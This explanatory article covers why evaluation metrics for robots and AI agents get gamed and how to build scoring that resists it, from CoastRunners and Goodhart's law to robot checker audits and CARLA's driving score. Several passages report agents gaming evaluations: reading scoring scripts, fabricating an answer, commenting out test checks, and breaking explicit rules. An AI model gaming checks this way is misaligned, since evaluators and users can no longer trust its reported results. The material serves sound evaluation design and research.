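# Why evaluation metrics for robots and agents get gamed, and how to design scoring that resists it

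## What a score stands for and who games it

Researchers compare robots, game-playing programs and software agents using benchmarks, which set every entrant the same tasks and score the results. People use the scores to rank systems and follow progress from year to year. A score matters because it stands for an ability, such as driving safely or repairing software. It is often possible to raise the score without having the ability, which is called gaming the evaluation. The common terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" mean much the same thing, although some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens while a system is still in training.

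OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. People who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The trained program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher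 than human players.

The metric is the rule that turns what a system did in an evaluation into a number, which in the boat race was the game's points. The intended task is what the designers want done, whether or not the metric measures it, and here that was to finish the race. A loophole is a behaviour or state that the metric rewards and the intended task does not, such as circling in the lagoon. Gaming means raising the score in ways that do not serve the intended task. The program that chose the boat's movements is a policy, and one recorded attempt from start to finish is a rollout. A harness is the software that gives a model its task and tools, runs it and collects the result. The harness here was OpenAI's Universe, a program for training and measuring agents. Many evaluations also have a success checker, the code or judge that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. A checker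 that counted only boats that crossed the finishing line would have failed the boat in the lagoon.

A loophole can exist for a long time without anyone using it. Most people who play CoastRunners want to complete the course, so the lagoon makes little difference to their scores. Loopholes are also hard to avoid. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no stand-in for a true objective is safe from this kind of exploitation. Whether a system uses a loophole requires separate evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes that evidence easier to get by planting known loopholes in text-based games, so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one. A system that uses a loophole may have found it by accident or by looking for it, and which of these is possible depends largely on who or what is doing the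 gaming.

### The learning algorithm, the agent and the team

A learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a policy during training, produced the loop in the lagoon. It receives rollouts and the reward for each, and it changes the numbers inside the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. This process requires no intention, and its input does not include the intended task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) demonstrated the consequence with small grid games in which the reward the learner received differed from a performance function that recorded what the experimenters wanted. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward but did poorly on the performance function. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any way to correct for the difference.

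In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues drew on around 60 such behaviours they had gathered at DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which is much easier than stacking. In another, human raters judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

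An agent can also game the score after training, during the test. A software agent built on a language model reads instructions and files, runs commands, often has internet access, and can sometimes open the scoring code. It can change its own answers, the files around it and, in a badly protected test, the checks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of tasks in text files, one of which was empty. They told the models in the prompt that code would check only whether every task had an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring script, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

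Agents game ordinary benchmarks too. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. They found that some agents had commented out the checks in a software test, while others had crashed a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular security flaw. Between 0.1 and 4.8 percent of logs contained a success due to cheating, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and they treat these figures as lower bounds.

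Intent is harder to judge in such an agent than in a learning algorithm. Some of the text that models produce while working reads like deliberate planning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that models trained with more reinforcement learning more often wrote that a high score was available without knowing the task, but could not tell whether these models reasoned about it more or only put more of their reasoning into words.

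The team that enters a system has the widest access. It can read the published tasks and rules, look at earlier scores, and choose the training data, the harness and the version to submit. Its members are people, so they can cheat in the everyday sense. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, audited 364 rollouts from the entry then in first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for agents that work at a computer's command line. The entry had reported a pass rate of 81.8 percent. The auditors concluded that its harness had covertly supplied correct answers in instruction files, and on two tasks those files clearly held the exact graded answers. When they replaced the result of every rollout that referred to the files with that of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7 percent, which would have put the entry in 14th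 place. The model may have had little to do with this, since reading the files a harness supplies is part of its normal work.

Teams can also game a metric without meaning to. A team that builds forty versions of a robot controller and submits the one that scored best on the public test has selected for a high score on that test, and some of what it selected may be useless elsewhere. Over time, the team also tends to shift its effort towards the tasks the metric counts.

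Gaming in training can carry over into the test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair was made by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model had a higher rate of gaming in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in coding settings, where much of this training takes place, and 43 percent elsewhere. Part of the increase may come from ability alone, because the earlier models struggled to get far enough in some of the harder settings to game anything. The researchers had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they could not say how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

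### Why loopholes attract effort

Suppose a tidying robot earns 10 points each time a sensor registers a block falling into a bin during a ten-minute test.

| What the robot does | Seconds per 10 points | Points in ten minutes | Blocks in the bin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches blocks from around the room | 40 | 150 | 15 |
| Drops one block in, lifts it out and drops it in again | 8 | 750 | 1 |

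Fetching takes four seconds per point and recycling takes 0.8, so anything that selects for points will favour recycling, whether it is a learning algorithm or a team under pressure to win. Inspection removes this advantage only if the judge catches at least four in five recycling runs. If the judge gives zero to every run caught recycling, and catches a fraction *q* of them, recycling still averages 750 × (1 − *q*) points, compared with 150 for fetching. A loophole can also involve doing less of the task. In the CARLA driving benchmark, a simulated car can score higher by stopping early than by finishing its route.

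A loophole does no harm until a search finds it. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the loophole, the chance of at least one hit in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. That is about 1 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 10,000, and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. Training increases the risk further because its attempts are not independent. After one lucky rollout earns an unusually high reward, the algorithm makes the same actions more likely, so a rare accident can become the policy's regular behaviour.

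Repeated attempts can make a score misleading even when no learning takes place. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of a program's output. They then ran the passing programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. More attempts produced more correct programs, but also more wrong ones that happened to pass, because the problems that need many attempts are the hard ones. The researchers counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and tried several penalties for a false pass. With these penalties, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even if computing time was free.

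In the same experiments, false passes made up a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models, so greater skill at the task made this accidental kind of gaming rarer. More capable systems therefore do not always game more, and search and skill can have opposite effects on gaming.

Making a learned policy more capable has often made it worse at the task its designers intended. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, Covid policy, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on these rewards, varied the networks' size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true objective separately. In five of the nine cases the true objective fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. One traffic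 reward measured average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

However, four of the nine flawed rewards caused no such fall, so a flawed metric does not always cause damage. In most cases the flawed reward correlated well with the true objective, including some in which the policy gamed it. A designer who checks a metric only by its correlation with the true objective could easily miss the flaw.

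The evidence is weaker for agents that get more time to think during a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low effort in all six models they compared, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and for each model, extra effort reduced gaming in at least one setting.

### Goodhart's law

This general pattern is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four reasons. They write *G* for the true goal and *M* for the metric, and imagine a regulator who keeps only the cases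 in which *M* is above some threshold. In an evaluation, the regulator is whoever picks winners by score.

In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for lucky noise. A laboratory that tests fifty robot arms on ten grasps each and buys the top scorer will usually find that it performs worse afterwards. If skill and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, the winner's expected skill is only half as far above average as its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes's rule shows how far to discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact metric can avoid the gap between score and goal. These claims are compatible because the discount corrects the estimate without making the metric less noisy.

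The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the metric and the goal used to move together. In CoastRunners, hitting more targets goes with more progress among players who are trying to race, but such players do nothing like circling the lagoon. This variant is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in data from ordinary play.

In the causal variant, the metric and the goal are correlated in the data, but raising the metric does not advance the goal. Strong players of a fast strategy game click more often than weak ones, but training a program to click often will not make it play well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models, in which informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

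The adversarial variant is the only one of the four that requires another person or agent with its own goals, so a score can go badly wrong with nobody working against it. A team might memorise the rooms of a navigation contest and submit a robot that replays stored routes. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its measurements because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the metric, and cautioned that its results might no longer hold once models could. Some agents in the CAISI logs commented out the checks in their own tests, which comes close to manipulating the metric in this way.

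El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between metric and goal are (the tail of the gap's distribution). The bin sensor that credits the same block without limit allows very large gaps, and a search for the highest scores will find the runs that have them.

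### Whether exploiting a loophole is a fault

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to call the boat's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives. If the purpose is to develop learning algorithms, and an Atari game is only a convenient test of whether an algorithm can maximise what it is given, then a loophole is as good a solution as any other, and finding one is a good sign because it shows ingenuity. If somebody wants the Lego blocks stacked, exploiting a loophole is a failure. On either view, they attribute the behaviour to the task specification rather than the algorithm.

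The lenient view is right only if people take the score to measure nothing more than the ability to maximise points. OpenAI meant its benchmark to measure performance on racing games. A score 20 percent above human players is no evidence that the algorithm could race, though it is good evidence that it could maximise points.

A surprising solution isn't necessarily gaming, either. The 37th move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in a game against the champion Lee Sedol startled experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block on one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. They attribute the difference to whether the task was specified correctly. In Go, the intended task is only to win under the rules, so an unexpected way of winning still accomplishes it.

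The lenient view is less useful to evaluators of finished models, because their readers want to know how a model will do on other work. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, holds that a measurement's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, not on whether the model understood it was breaking an expectation. NIST adds that a loophole is unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the instructions, since they do the harder work and may score lower. This is persuasive as a rule for scoring, but it leaves open whether the gaming reveals anything about how the model would behave outside the test.

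Misunderstanding what the designers wanted may not explain all gaming by agents. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model which pursues a goal by unauthorised means could cause harm in real use. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the cybersecurity tasks had clear rules, and models took some actions that were explicitly prohibited, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had no such rule to break. The outlet puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1 percent. If gaming were only a misunderstanding, a plain instruction should end it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by telling models not to use the specific exploit in each setting. Gaming fell in every model except one that had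 started at a low rate. It almost vanished in a task about logging sales, but much of it remained in the coding tasks.

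## Deciding what counts as success

To score a robot, someone has to turn an instruction such as "put the red block on the blue one" into a test that each attempt passes or fails. People know without being told that the red block should stay the right way up and that the robot should let go of it afterwards. A program tests only the conditions its author wrote down, using quantities its author could measure. A human judge can apply common sense, but has to rely on what the camera shows.

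### The flipped brick and the apparent grasp

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained the simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it. The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and place it on another. When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, the arm did not learn the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. They therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. The grasping reward depended only on the brick being at least 3 cm above the table, not on the position of the fingers, because the researchers took this height to be "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

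To measure a brick's height, a programmer has to choose a point on the brick. In one version of the reward, the researchers chose the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues say was the bottom face, so flipping the brick counted as grasping it. A better point would have removed this loophole, but height would still have been only a stand-in for a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stack would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, though even then the arm would not have to let go.

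Popov and colleagues ran into other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, it kept hold of the brick because letting go would have lost it the grasping reward before it earned anything for the stack. They also found that they could do without the smaller rewards by starting each training attempt partway through a successful one. The arm then completed the stack often enough to learn from the final reward alone. This leaves fewer conditions to get wrong, but it needs a human demonstrator or an already trained policy to supply the starting points.

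Another approach is to have people judge the behaviour directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip looked better. They then trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts these choices. If *R*(A) is the total reward the network assigns to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

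e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B)).

Training adjusts the policy to maximise this predicted reward while people keep judging new clips. With about 900 judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes how this method produced the robot hand that was between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it. The reward model allows for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. This helps with scattered mistakes, but if people make the same mistake every time they see a certain view, the model learns it as a preference. OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In both the Lego task and the grasping task, a learning algorithm found the loophole by trial and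 error.

### Why an expert demonstration proves little

Simulated robot benchmarks mostly rely on hand-written success checkers, which read the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers in three recent robot-arm benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, for two kinds of error. A phantom success is an attempt that passes without fulfilling the instruction. In RoboTwin's "shake bottle" task, for example, the robot passes once it has lifted the bottle 3 cm, even if it never shakes it. A silent failure is an attempt that fulfils the instruction but is marked as failed. In "pick dual bottles", the robot can pick up one bottle with each arm, as instructed, and still fail because it did not bring them to the centre of the table.

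RoboTwin tested its checkers with a scripted expert for each task, a program that carries out the task in a fixed way, and kept a test case only if the expert passed it. This shows that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task, but a checker that always returned "success" would pass too. If the expert always shakes the bottle, the test cannot reveal that the checker ignores shaking. Nor can it reveal that a checker requires both bottles to be brought to the centre if the expert always brings them there. Learned policies stop early, drop things and take unusual routes, so they reach many states that the expert never does.

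### How SimAudit finds errors

Song and colleagues built a tool called SimAudit to search those other states. It works in four stages, which they call read, guess, stage and review.

In the reading stage, a language model receives the instruction, the checker's code, the loop that runs the evaluation and, where there is one, the scripted expert. It first writes down what must be true for the task to count as done, using only the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, using only the code. Writing them separately keeps the checker's conditions from influencing the model's interpretation of the task.

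In the guessing stage, the model looks for differences between the two descriptions. For each task, it proposes up to four states and predicts the wrong verdict the checker will give in each. It proposed 568 cases across 142 tasks.

A mismatch in the code matters only if a robot can reach the state in question, so the model next tries to produce each state in the unmodified simulator. It writes a short program, called a probe, that uses the benchmark's own robot movements where possible, and revises the probe if it fails. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases.

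A separate vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, does the review. It receives the instruction, pictures from several cameras and the checker's verdict at each moment, but never the code. It discards cases in which the pictures do not show the claimed error, and cases in which the state exists only because the probe forced an object into place, such as leaving it floating in the air. About two-thirds of the 183 cases failed this review. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures.

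The review stage matters because reading the code produced many false alarms. Of the 91 RoboTwin cases that reached review, the reviewer rejected 37 as physically unrealistic and 19 as wrong, and could not see the claimed state in another three. A designer who repaired every suspected fault would have changed many checkers that worked.

The 61 defects appear to be real, since two human annotators independently examined each one and agreed with all of them. The annotators also examined a random sample of 50 rejected cases and found no genuine defects, which suggests that at most about 6 percent of the reviewer's rejections were wrong. Neither check covers errors that the language model never proposed, so 61 is best read as a minimum. An earlier manual audit of several robot benchmarks found similar faults, but SimAudit can cover every task in a benchmark, at an average of $0.78 and 18 minutes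 per task.

### Five causes of checker errors

Song and colleagues assigned each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Example | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition: the checker leaves out something the instruction requires | "Shake bottle" never tests for shaking | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement: the checker adds something the instruction does not mention | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
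| Proxy signal: the checker reads an indirect sign of the physical state | The checker reads the command sent to the gripper, not the position of its fingers | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry: the permitted region is too large | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success: the condition holds only for a moment | A stack of three blocks passes just before it topples | 3 | 0 |

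The block stack shows how a reasonable tolerance can produce a false success. The checker allows each block to overhang the one below by a small amount, but across three blocks these overhangs can add up and make the stack unstable. In the probe, the stack was falling within 60 milliseconds, but it had passed the check at the first step, so the benchmark had already ended the episode and recorded a success.

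The benchmarks erred in different directions. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects were phantom successes. Many came from shared code that tests only contact and horizontal distance, so the fault affects every task that uses it. For example, fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in the colander. In RoboDojo, nine of the 12 defects were silent failures, which penalise robots that did the task. RoboTwin had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. Faulty checkers can therefore lower scores as well as inflate them, and a designer who looks only for ways to cheat will miss the silent failures.

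### A mouse held above its stand

RoboTwin's "place object stand" task is an example of these errors. The instruction is to place an object on a stand. The checker returns success if the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers were last commanded to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

SimAudit's probe used the benchmark's own movements to pick up a computer mouse, carry it over the stand and lift it. The checker then returned failure. The probe commanded the gripper to open, and on the next simulation step, before the fingers had time to move, the checker returned success. The episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

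The designers presumably used the gripper command because it is easy to read and usually matches what the fingers do a moment later. But the benchmark stops at the first success, so it doesn't wait for the fingers to move. Relying on the command can also make the checker silently reject a completed task. RoboTwin treats a gripper as open only when the command is above 0.8, on a scale where higher means more open. In "place empty cup", a robot can set the cup on its coaster and withdraw its arm, but the checker will still return failure while the command stays at 0.7.

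Song and colleagues also tested how much the early verdict matters. RoboTwin had ten defects in which the checker recorded a success while the robot still held the object. When the researchers let all ten probes continue with the gripper commanded open, the object ended up in the right place each time. Crediting a policy slightly early therefore does little harm if it was about to let go. But if it would have stopped there, it gets credit for a task it never finished, and the benchmark's recording ends too soon to show which would have happened.

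### Repairing a checker

Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checkers in three steps, in a fixed order because each step depends on the one before.

The first fix was to measure the physical state directly. The repaired checker treats the gripper as holding an object if parts of the gripper exert force on it, whatever the latest command was. It rejects the mouse held above the stand because the fingers are still pressing on the mouse.

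They then matched the conditions to the instruction by adding whatever was missing, such as a test that the bottle has been shaken, and removing requirements the instruction does not mention, such as bringing two bottles to the centre of the table.

Finally, they required all the conditions to hold for one second before an attempt passed, which excluded the toppling blocks.

One repair is often not enough, as in the mouse example. If a designer corrected only the test for whether the gripper has let go, the checker would return success as soon as the fingers opened, although the mouse would still need about a fifth of a second to fall 21 cm. Requiring contact with the stand would fix this, but the checker would still accept a mouse that touched the stand and bounced off. Requiring the contact to last a second would rule that out too, with the small drawback that a robot that finishes in the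 last second before the time limit would now fail.

To check that the repairs had not made the tasks too hard, Song and colleagues ran the scripted experts again, and the repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. They also kept the states that had revealed the 61 defects as permanent tests. Adding these states makes a better check than using the experts alone, because they include both incomplete attempts and unusual but valid ones. The checkers could still make errors in states that neither set contains.

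### What the repairs did to published policies

The audit's probes were built to expose checker errors, so they do not show how often ordinary policies benefit from those errors. To measure this, Song and colleagues ran released policies and scored each rollout with both the original and the repaired checker. They let the robot continue after the original checker returned success, so a policy about to finish the task could still do so. The table gives two policies from each benchmark.

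| Benchmark | Policy | Original success rate (%) | Repaired success rate (%) | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 3.3 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

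Scores fell for all five policies on RoboTwin. On RoboCasa365, scores fell for four of the six policies and did not change for the other two. All six scores on RoboDojo rose. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

The largest change, 9.1 percent of VPP's verdicts, is probably higher than the share across the whole benchmark. Song and colleagues ran RoboDojo only on the 11 tasks in which they had found a defect, with ten layouts of each, so 9.1 percent is ten of 110 attempts. They chose the RoboCasa365 tasks in the same way. The RoboTwin figures are more representative because they cover all 50 tasks, and there the repairs changed between 3.1 and 5.6 percent of verdicts. The rankings stayed the same after the repairs, but VPP's gap behind Rex-M1 on RoboDojo shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, which is a single attempt.

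The effect on individual tasks was sometimes much larger. In "click bell", the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95 percent to 20 percent. Its gripper often stopped just above the bell, and the original checker accepted this because the simulator can report contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. Another policy, π0.5, lost all its successes on this task, while LingBot-VA lost none. An average over 50 tasks hides such differences, since a fall of 75 points on one task lowers the average by only 1.5 points. In "move stapler pad", the original checker was too strict. It gave the policy Evo-1 no successes because the stapler was a few degrees off a required angle that the instruction does not mention. With the repaired checker, Evo-1 succeeded in most attempts.

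The number of defects of each kind was a poor guide to how many verdicts they changed. In RoboTwin, transient success was the main cause of only one defect, but requiring success to last accounted for 50 of the 205 changed verdicts. Pressing without contact affected just three tasks but accounted for 92. Designers should therefore prioritize repairs by how often real policies reach a faulty state, which they can learn only by rescoring rollouts.

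Song and colleagues measured how often policies reached these states but did not investigate why, so none of this shows that the policies had learned to exploit the loopholes. A gripper that stops 1 cm above a bell because it is imprecise gets the same credit as one that has learned to stop there. The danger is greater when the checker also supplies the training reward, as it already does for some robot policies. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, gives the example of SimpleVLA-RL, whose only reward is the simulator's success check. According to the survey, researchers have shown language models learning to pass a final check on reasoning problems without doing the task, but have not yet shown this with robot policies. The flipped brick is close to an example, although the reward there was for an intermediate step.

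### Using a vision-language model as the judge

Hand-written checkers work best in simulation, because the simulator can report exactly where every object is. On a real robot, software has to estimate those positions from cameras and other sensors. Many checkers also look only at the final state, which cannot show whether a bottle was shaken. Wan and colleagues describe a remedy in which the required events and their timing are written in a formal language and the whole rollout is checked against it. This still requires reliable information about the objects, so on real robots researchers often give a vision-language model a video and the instruction and ask whether the robot succeeded.

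Wan and colleagues compare such methods by availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how well a high score reflects performance on the task). They find that more available methods tend to be less credible. Human judgement is closest to what the designers want, but it is slow and expensive. A vision-language model can judge thousands of attempts at many tasks without anyone writing a checker for each task, but the accuracy of its verdicts depends on how well it interprets the video.

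In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how accurate that reading is. They collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 of them using real robots, and compared the verdicts of 13 models with the outcomes each source recorded. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of successes and failures that a model recognises, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. They did not test the largest current models, which may do better.

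The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved, and badly when it depended on contact. The best score on one set of simple tasks with real robots was 0.95, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a part might stop just short of its socket. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning written by Gemma-4-31B, the strongest openly available model in the test, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one case, it judged that the robot had succeeded because grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, although two other views showed them still on the table. The human judges in 2017 made a similar mistake, though they had no other views to correct it. Navasardyan and colleagues stress that they read only a small share of the errors from one model, and did so informally.

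Models trained to detect robot failures did no better. All five scored below the general models they were made from, though two did so only by a tiny margin. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent, but about 80 percent of the attempts in its original test were failures. In FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A program that always answered "failure" would therefore have come close to its published score. Anyone choosing a judge should ask for its accuracy on successes and on failures separately.

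Gemini judged slightly better when a model first found the part of the picture that decided the outcome and Gemini then saw only that part. Its average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, while the best single model scored 0.76 in that comparison, but the vote cost about three times as much. Neither method solved the assembly tasks. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact that the cameras miss, but the models did not receive these signals.

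Current evidence favors hand-written checkers over model judges in simulation, even though the checkers need auditing. On RoboTwin, the original and repaired checkers disagreed on at most 5.6 percent of any policy's attempts, while the best model in FailBench was wrong on about 23 percent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, FailBench deliberately includes many failures, and the repaired checkers may still contain errors. FailBench also takes the correct answers for its simulated attempts from the simulators' own success checks, so if a check is wrong, a model that judges the attempt correctly is marked wrong.

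SimAudit uses the two methods together. Its vision-language reviewer judged pictures of the relevant objects, taken at the moments when the checker's verdict changed, rather than a distant video of the whole attempt. Human annotators then confirmed the results. On a real robot, designers can copy some of this by placing a camera close to the point of contact, adding a force sensor and having people review a sample of the verdicts.

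How accurate a judge needs to be also depends on its use. Wan and colleagues argue that good average accuracy can be enough to rank policies that were produced without access to the judge's scores. But they argue that a judge that supplies the reward in training should have no region of errors a policy could exploit. The human judges fooled by the apparent grasp would fail this stricter standard however accurate they were on other clips, because the policy learned to produce the view that misled them.

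## Combining progress, time and penalties into one score

Pass-or-fail scoring suits a short task such as stacking one block on another. On a long task, it gives a car that drives nine kilometres and misses the last turning the same result as a car that never moves. Designers of long tests therefore give credit for progress, deduct points for mistakes or slowness, and combine everything into one number. The formula determines how many mistakes a given amount of progress can offset. If that balance is wrong, entrants can score higher by doing less of the task, even when every measurement behind the score is accurate.

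### How CARLA's formula rewarded stopping early

CARLA is an open driving simulator, and its organisers run a public leaderboard for self-driving software. Each entry drives a set of routes through simulated towns, where it must merge into traffic, obey lights and avoid pedestrians. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1, and every infraction multiplied it by a fixed number, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. An entry's overall score was the average of its route scores.

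The penalty factor multiplied all the points the car had earned on the route, so a late collision also reduced the credit for earlier driving. Suppose a car would hit one vehicle a third of the way along its route and another at two-thirds. It scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 if it finishes the route, but 67 × 0.6 = 40 if it stops just before the second collision.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays in general. Let *x* be the fraction of the route that the car drives, *L* the length of the route in kilometres, and *I* the number by which infractions multiply the penalty factor in an average kilometre. After *xL* kilometres the penalty factor is about *I*^(*xL*), so the expected score is roughly

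*S*(*x*) = 100 · *x* · *I*^(*xL*).

Driving further raises *x* but lowers *I*^(*xL*), because *I* is less than 1. The slope of the score is

*S*′(*x*) = 100 · *I*^(*xL*) · (1 + *xL* ln *I*).

Since ln *I* is negative, the slope starts positive and falls to zero at

*x* = −1 / (*L* ln *I*).

Beyond this point every extra metre lowers the expected score. The car does best to finish the route if the formula gives 1 or more, and to stop early if it gives less. The formula gives less than 1 when *I* < e^(−1/*L*), or equivalently when the penalty factor for the whole route, *I*^*L*, is below 1/e (about 0.37). Two collisions with vehicles are enough to bring the factor below this threshold, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

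For their own driving model, TransFuser++, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated *L* = 10.295 and *I* = 0.43 on a set of 20 long routes. On routes of that length, stopping early can raise the score whenever *I* is below 0.907. Their model's score peaks if it stops at *x* = 0.115, or 1.18 km. The formula gives about 4.2 points for stopping there and 0.02 for finishing. The best stopping distance in kilometres, −1/ln *I*, doesn't depend on the length of the route, so this model would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km on either a 5 km or a 50 km route.

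The researchers then tested this by programming the car to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km, slightly beyond the calculated optimum because their inputs were only estimates. Averaged over three evaluations, stopping raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better and route completion fell from 68.5 percent to 11.5 percent. When they kept the test town out of the training data, stopping raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73, again without improving the driving.

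The formula for *S*(*x*) only roughly predicts such results. For a car that drives 68.5 percent of the route, it predicts a score of about 0.2, but the measured score was 0.96. This is probably because infractions cluster on some routes. The leaderboard averages the scores of separate routes, so a few cleaner routes can raise the overall score.

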